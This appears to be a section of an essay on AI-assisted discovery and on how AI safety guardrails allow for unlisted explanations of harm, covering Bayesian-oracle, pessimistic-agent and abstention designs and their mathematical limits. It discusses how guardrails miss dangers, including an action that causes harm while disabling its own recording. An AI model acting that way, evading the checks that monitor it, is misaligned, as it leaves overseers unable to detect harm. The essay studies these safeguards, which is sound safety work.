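### Why several systems may miss the same theory

Even if the measurements are uncertain, there is good reason to expect AI systems to share blind spots, because they learn from largely the same literature, which omits the same things. Bisht and colleagues point out that scientists seldom publish failed experiments or write down the practical tricks they use in the laboratory. In 2016, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain compounds. The model was then better than experienced chemists at predicting conditions for making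 new ones. If the main clue to a theory was never published, systems that learned only from published papers may all miss it.

Later stages of training can narrow the range further. Companies train their models to give answers that people rate highly, and Bisht and colleagues cite evidence that this makes outputs less varied. People who evaluate scientific hypotheses may prefer ideas that resemble the ones they know. Companies also train some models on text written by other models, which can pass on biases that are invisible in any single answer.

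Adding a second model as a critic may not help, because a critic usually chooses among ideas the first model has already produced. The systems may also respond badly to evidence. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields, in which AI agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a refuted belief in only 26%.

Human scientists share some of these faults. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal with a symmetry that the accepted theory ruled out. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded his result. But many scientists dismissed it too, and it came to be accepted partly because Shechtman persisted. Different experiences and stubborn loyalties give a community of people some protection against shared errors, and many copies of one model would lack that protection.

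Widespread use of AI may also narrow what people study. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers that found scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. These scientists may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, and a system that helps with existing research is different from one that looks for new theories. But if most scientists consult similar models, their searches for rival theories could also become less independent of one another.

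### Where machines have found what people missed

Machines have found some things that people overlooked. According to Physics World, Mario Krenn's research group showed in 2016 that automated search could design previously unknown experiments for putting light into complicated quantum states. Later, similar programs revealed physical mechanisms that researchers had not recognised. A machine can help people find a new explanation without stating it, because a physicist who studies a strange but successful design may discover why it works.

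Some of the best-checked results are in mathematics. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to arrange 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size. The previous record was 592, and anyone with a computer can check the new arrangement. Zahavy also cites Aristotle, a system that has produced verified solutions to open research questions. Bisht and colleagues leave mathematics out of their criticism because software can check a formal proof within seconds and report where it fails.

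Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind makes the case for AI in the natural sciences in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), using the company's systems as examples. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME has proposed 2.2 million crystal structures. Bisht and colleagues report that other laboratories had made 736 of these crystals by the time GNoME's paper appeared. But a later assessment found that the overwhelming majority of the proposed structures were not new, not possible to make with current technology, or not useful.

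*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that the debate about jumps remains open because laboratory tests in biology have confirmed selected predictions from Google's Co-Scientist. We can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many other predictions failed.

One of Co-Scientist's successes resembles the hidden-answer test. In 2025 microbiologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question they had answered in unpublished work. Its leading suggestion matched their answer, that the DNA uses tails from different kinds of virus. The system had connected published facts in a useful way, but part of the answer was already available to it, because the group had reported in a 2023 paper that this DNA takes tails from viruses.

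### Solving a problem and finding a new kind of explanation

In most of these successes, machines found answers nobody had thought of, but people had already stated the problem and decided what kind of answer to look for. Biologists had wanted to predict protein shapes for about 50 years, and could compare each prediction with a measured structure. Mathematicians who study arrangements of touching spheres had already defined exactly what would count as a better one.

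A new theory may change what needs explaining. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Lorentz and Einstein responded when experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter, which hides the effect. Einstein started from two principles about moving observers and didn't need an ether. Both theories initially explained the results, so a system that judged theories only by how well they fitted those results would have had no reason to look for Einstein's once it had Lorentz's.

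The line between solving a stated problem and introducing a new idea isn't sharp, though. In 1900 Max Planck was trying to derive a formula for the light that hot objects give off, and found he had to treat energy as coming in separate amounts. Much of quantum physics grew out of that assumption. A machine that solves enough hard problems might also introduce an idea that matters well beyond the original question. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that Zahavy's question about where new rules come from applies to mathematics too, and that none of induction, deduction and abduction can answer it alone.

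How well AI systems can find explanations that people have missed probably depends a great deal on how quickly people can check their proposals. A program can try millions of arrangements of spheres and keep the best, even if most are poor. Making and measuring a single new material can take months, so a system has to propose good candidates early. An explanation of how an untested action could cause harm is usually even harder to check, because the most direct test is to carry out the action.

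## Can a safety decision allow for an explanation that was never proposed?

A guardrail has to decide before anyone carries out the action. Suppose the explanations on its list give an action a probability p of causing harm, and explanations that nobody has listed have a combined probability of c. If none of the unlisted explanations makes the action harmful, the probability of harm is (1 − c)p. If they all make harm certain, it is (1 − c)p + c. So

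(1 − c)p ≤ P(harm) ≤ (1 − c)p + c

Suppose p is 0.0001 and the guardrail blocks anything above 0.001. Judged by the list alone, the action's risk is a tenth of the threshold. But a designer who wants to be safe in the worst case has to keep the upper limit below 0.001, which requires c to be less than about 0.0009. Reserving a probability of 0.001 for unlisted explanations would therefore be enough to block the action.

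The worst case may overstate the risk, since many unlisted explanations would make the action harmless. If h is the average probability of harm across the unlisted explanations, the total probability of harm is (1 − c)p + ch. The table shows how small h has to be for the guardrail to allow the action.

| Reserve for unlisted explanations (c) | Worst-case probability of harm | Highest h that still allows the action |
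|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.06% | any |
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.19% |

Dawid and Wells thought it was rarely wise to set the chance of an unknown explanation below 1%. A guardrail built on this advice could allow the action only if its designers had some reason to think that, if the true explanation was not on their list, the chance of harm would be less than about one in eleven.

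### What could justify so small a reserve?

One possible justification is a long record of complete lists. If the system's list had contained the truth in all of about 3,300 independent cases, a designer could be 95% confident that c was below 0.0009. But she would have to know the truth in each case, and the new case would have to resemble the old ones.

A record of the actions themselves is easier to collect and more useful. If people have done something 3,000 times in similar conditions without harm, the probability of harm is below 0.001 with about 95% confidence, whatever the explanation, so the guardrail hardly needs its list. This works well for routine actions, but the record can count against an action that looks safe in theory. For example, new dams fail about once in 300 first fillings, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 could never approve a first filling on that record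 alone.

Physical limits can also help. A program on a computer with no network connection can't send an email, and the designers can rely on this without knowing what the program might be trying to do. However, they still have to assume that there is no connection, and that assumption might be wrong in a way they haven't thought of.

None of these justifications helps much with an action that is both new and powerful. The next question is whether using the list more cautiously could make up for the explanations missing from it.

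### Trusting the most alarming plausible theory

A guardrail can use the theory that predicts the most harm instead of averaging over theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One of them has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine members think an action is harmless and the tenth gives it a 50% chance of causing harm. Averaging gives 5%, which is far too low if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's.

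Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to take seriously. One rule in the paper multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the highest product. If the data are independent observations from a fixed process, then after enough observations the true probability of harm is no higher than the chosen theory's estimate. This is because evidence eventually makes the true theory more probable than any other, so a theory with a higher product must predict a higher probability of harm than the true one.

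The result doesn't tell anyone how many observations are enough. It also doesn't apply to an agent whose actions change what it observes next, and Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independent observations unrealistic. They therefore prove another result that does without it. Let w be the probability of the true theory before an observation z, and w′ its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule gives

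1/w′ = (1/w) × P(z) / P(z | true theory)

where P(z) is the average prediction of all the listed theories. To find the expected value of 1/w′, we multiply by P(z | true theory) and add up over every possible z. The two likelihoods cancel, and what remains is 1/w times a sum of probabilities that can't exceed one. So 1/w never rises on average, just as a gambler's money doesn't rise on average in a fair game. A gambler in such a game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying his money by 20. It follows that the true theory has at least a 95% chance of never falling below a twentieth of its prior.

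A guardrail can keep every theory that is not too improbable compared with the theories ranked above it, and use the highest estimate of harm among them. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million, and the designers want 95% confidence that the guardrail will never underestimate the harm, they have to keep theories with as little as about one twenty-millionth of the probability of those ranked above them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding all of these theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

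They tested their guardrails in a simple game. A player chooses among ten options, each with ten features that may or may not be present. A hidden rule determines which features earn a reward, and a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game. In 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, a guardrail that kept very improbable theories rejected almost every move, while one that kept only the leading theories allowed frequent explosions. At settings between these extremes, the cautious guardrail did about as well as plain averaging, sometimes slightly better or worse.

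Even a guardrail with access to the hidden rule allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%, because 25 moves with a 10% risk each have a combined risk of 93%. With a threshold of 0.1%, a thousand actions that only just pass could still have a combined risk of 63%.

The hidden rule was always one of the 1,024 rules that the guardrails considered. Both mathematical results also assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero.

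### Avoiding whatever has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved a result that seems to cover dangers nobody has thought of. They describe an agent that seeks rewards and considers many world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until together they hold a share β of its belief, such as 99%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It can also ask a mentor, perhaps a human, to choose for it.

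Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The designers don't have to describe it or even know about it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / w(E)

where w(E) is the prior of a particular world-model. This model matches the true world exactly until E happens, after which every reward is zero for ever. It makes the same predictions as the true model for as long as E has not happened, so evidence never lowers its probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always has this model in mind and avoids E, because in that model E would cost it everything.

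The guarantee is impressive, but it requires extreme pessimism. If the disaster model has a prior of one in a billion, the agent must leave out less than one part in 20 billion of its belief to keep the chance of causing E below 5%. The argument works for any event that the agent's models can detect, so an agent that pessimistic would also avoid many harmless things, such as giving the first dose of a new vaccine, because they had never happened before.

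The agent's models must also include the true world and its disastrous twin. Cohen and Hutter point out that this assumption is innocuous if the agent considers every model that a computer could in principle approximate. But nobody can calculate the posterior over such a large set. A practical agent would have to work with the models its proposal mechanism produced, and the disaster model for E might not be one of them. So the theorem protects against dangers the designers haven't thought of only if the agent's own models include them.

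### What happens when the true theory is missing

If the true theory isn't on the list, evidence doesn't make the posterior spread out in confusion. With independent observations, the posterior usually concentrates on the least bad theory available. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the theory with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. For each theory, relative entropy is the average, over data that the true process generates, of

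log [ P(data | truth) / P(data | theory) ]

The least bad theory can be very wrong about harm. Suppose that a new valve fails in 3% of its uses, but the list contains only a theory on which it fails in 0.1% and one on which it fails in 20%. After 200 uses with six failures, the evidence favours the 0.1% theory by

(0.001 / 0.2)⁶ × (0.999 / 0.8)¹⁹⁴ ≈ 81,000 to 1

A guardrail that started with equal priors would now assign more than 99.99% probability to a theory that understates the valve's risk by a factor of 30. Using the most alarming plausible theory would help only while the 20% theory still counted as plausible. The guardrail would then block the valve, though its estimate of the risk would be much too high.

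The posterior doesn't always settle, either. In another example from Bengio and colleagues, the list contains two coins with equal and opposite biases, but the real coin is fair. Suppose the listed coins land heads 70% and 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 100 tosses, there is a better than one in three chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more, in which case the system gives at least 99.97% probability to one of two false theories. If the tosses continue forever, the system will almost certainly switch infinitely many times between being nearly sure of one theory and nearly sure of the other.

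A missing theory doesn't always matter for safety. If one of the listed theories happens to be right about harm, relying on the highest estimate of harm still gives a safe answer. Selective realists similarly hope that a false theory will be right about the parts we depend on. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that any listed theory will be right about harm.

### Looking for new theories when the old ones fail

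Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is one of those under consideration, and M-open if it may not be. The guarantees above apply to M-closed problems. The scientists Stanford studied faced M-open problems, and a guardrail that evaluates new kinds of action probably does too.

The obvious precaution is to check predictions against new data, which works very well for the valve. On the 0.1% theory, the chance of six or more failures in 200 uses is less than one in ten million, so anyone who looked would see that something was wrong. Bayes' rule had still given this theory almost all of the probability, because the posterior only compares theories with each other. But a predictive check needs enough data. If the valve really failed in 0.3% of its uses, three times the guardrail's threshold, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 200 uses.

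A failed check shows that the list is missing an explanation, but not which one. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that tries to find the missing explanation automatically. It keeps a pool of models, uses ordinary numerical code to weigh them by approximate Bayesian inference, and chooses experiments for which their predictions differ. When the predictions are too inaccurate, the program shows the data to a language model and asks for new candidates, which the numerical code then weighs alongside the old ones.

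In the main test, the program had to discover formulas for the speed of 57 simulated chemical reactions. It began with nine textbook formulas, up to 12 proposals from the language model and three measurements, and could choose 22 more measurements. In one reaction, a poor fit triggered new proposals at steps 6 and 15, and the second round produced a formula that sharply reduced the errors. Overall, the program needed many fewer measurements than its main competitor, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas. (The comparison covers 115 of 171 attempted runs, those in which the competitor could be evaluated at every stage.)

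It also made an instructive mistake. In one reaction the true speed was proportional to C^α, where C is the concentration of an ingredient and α is a constant. After 15 measurements, the program's best formula made the speed proportional to

Cⁿ / (Kⁿ + Cⁿ)

Its error was 0.115, more than twice the limit of 0.05, while the competitor passed with 0.018. When C is much smaller than K, the two kinds of formula can give almost the same speed. At high concentrations, the program's formula levels off while the true speed keeps rising. Chemical plant operators who relied on the program's formula could eventually find the reaction running faster than they expected.

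Adding candidates also helps little if they all share a mistaken assumption. For one of Murphy's simulated neurons, two versions of the program chose from the same set of proposed mechanisms. The version whose models allowed for random fluctuations had a prediction error of 0.38. The version that used only deterministic equations, and weighed them more crudely, had an error of 7.41.

The main limitation for a guardrail is how the program assigns probability. Murphy writes that "there is no separate catch-all mass", so the weights of the models in the pool always add up to one. In the harm calculation, c is therefore zero both before and after the program discovers that it had missed something. This does little damage in Murphy's experiments, because they test predictions and Murphy does not claim that the weights are reliable probabilities of having found the true mechanism. A safety decision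 would need an estimate of c from another source.

Pu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization*, apply a similar idea to scientific principles written in ordinary language. Their system, PiEvo, directs language models that search for materials or molecules with some desirable property. Each result receives an anomaly score of

1 − exp(−|result − prediction| / s)

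where s is a standard deviation that combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise in the measurement. A result two standard deviations from the prediction scores 0.86, and one three away scores 0.95. Scores above a threshold lead the system to propose a new principle. It then recalculates the probability of every principle from the entire history of results, and adopts the new one only if it explains them better.

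Pu and colleagues tested PiEvo on optical nanomaterials, biologically active molecules, superconductors and metal compounds, with 24 trials per search. Its average solution quality was about 91% or 93%, depending on the language model, roughly 30% better than the best earlier system, which used fixed principles. PiEvo also converged 83% faster. These are good results for finding useful materials, though the "experiments" were predictions from other computer models. The results don't show how often the new principles were true, since a false principle can lead to a good molecule.

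Pu and colleagues also prove that the system's beliefs will concentrate on the best principle, provided it has "a calibrated generator". The system can't come to believe a principle it never proposed, so the proof assumes much of what a guardrail's designers would like to know. A theory that makes vague predictions is also less likely to prompt a search for a better one, because its errors get lower anomaly scores. An error of six units scores 0.95 if s is 2 but only 0.63 if s is 6.

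### Why some missing theories raise no alarm

Both programs look for new explanations when the old ones fit badly. Suppose the list contains a theory T but not a theory T′, which nobody has proposed and which gives every observation so far the same probability as T does. The two theories differ only about a new action, which is safe if T is true and dangerous if T′ is true.

A test of fit cannot help here, because its result depends only on the list and the data, and T and T′ generate the same data with the same probabilities. The test will therefore raise an alarm equally often whichever is true, so if it gives a false alarm 5% of the time when T is true, it will also give an alarm only 5% of the time when T′ is true. More data of the same kind makes no difference. Astronomers in 1882 had a warning in the excess movement of Mercury's orbit, but physicists in 1785 had no such warning that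 Newton's mechanics would fail at high speeds.

Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper gives an example closer to a guardrail's work. Under one theory, the data show whether harm has occurred, and under another, they show only whether anybody recorded it. As long as the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so evidence can't favour either. Their predictions differ for an action that would cause harm and also disable the recording. If the system has proposed only the theory about records, it will predict no recorded harm and rate the action as safe. If it has proposed both and keeps every plausible theory, it can refuse to be the first to tamper with the recording.

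The system therefore has to look for dangerous explanations even when nothing seems wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. This seems promising, because someone can see that a fire might block the only exit without having a complete theory of the building. The system can also feasibly consider more dangers if it doesn't have to build a whole world-model for each one. But the mechanism that proposes the stories still needs good enough coverage.

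For any action, we can invent a theory that fits all past evidence and predicts disaster if someone takes the action, and another that predicts disaster if no one does. Since past evidence can't distinguish these theories from their harmless versions, the guardrail's decision depends on their priors. Under the length penalty that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, a hidden danger that takes ten extra bits to describe would have enough weight to reach the guardrail's threshold if it made harm certain, while one that takes 30 would make no difference. This penalty may be a reasonable way to avoid being paralysed by invented disasters, but it discounts real dangers just as heavily when they take as long to describe.

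### Declining to decide

A guardrail can also abstain. In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues let the system return "noprediction" instead of an answer, which can trigger a safe fallback. The system abstains if answering would raise the log-odds of harm too far above the log-odds if it abstained. (The log-odds of a probability q are the logarithm of q / (1 − q).)

Comparing the action with abstention is sensible because refusing to act can also cause harm. A guardrail that assumed the worst about everything would reject both options, since either could lead to an unlisted disaster. But the comparison depends on how we treat the reserve, the probability set aside for unlisted explanations. Suppose that on the listed explanations the action has a 0.01% chance of causing harm and abstaining has a 0.001% chance, so the odds of harm are ten times higher for the action. If we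 add a 1% reserve that makes harm certain in both cases, the odds are less than 1% higher for the action. Treating the reserve this way is right if the unlisted dangers really are the same for both options. An untried action probably has more of them than waiting does, but nobody knows how many more.

A system that abstains when its theories disagree, or when its estimate of harm is high, will still answer confidently if all its theories omit the same danger. A better rule might be to abstain when an action is unlike anything in the record, however safe it looks. The system wouldn't have to imagine the danger, but it would have to judge which differences matter, and its theories may omit those too. Asbestos would have seemed much like other insulating fibres to someone who didn't know how it affects the lungs.

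Abstaining from a new action means losing its possible benefits. Designers can reduce that loss by first allowing the action on a small scale, where they could observe and undo any harm. If the correct explanation was never proposed, some predictions may fail during the trial, and a check can catch those failures. A small trial doesn't help with harm that appears decades later, or only when many people do the same thing.

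Finally, the fallback has to be safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor for help when every option looks disastrous in the worst case, or when it thinks the mentor might do much better. They prove that these requests become vanishingly rare and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. But their safety theorem explicitly allows the mentor to cause the unprecedented event. If the agent lacks an explanation because no human has thought of it, a human mentor will lack it too and may approve the action.
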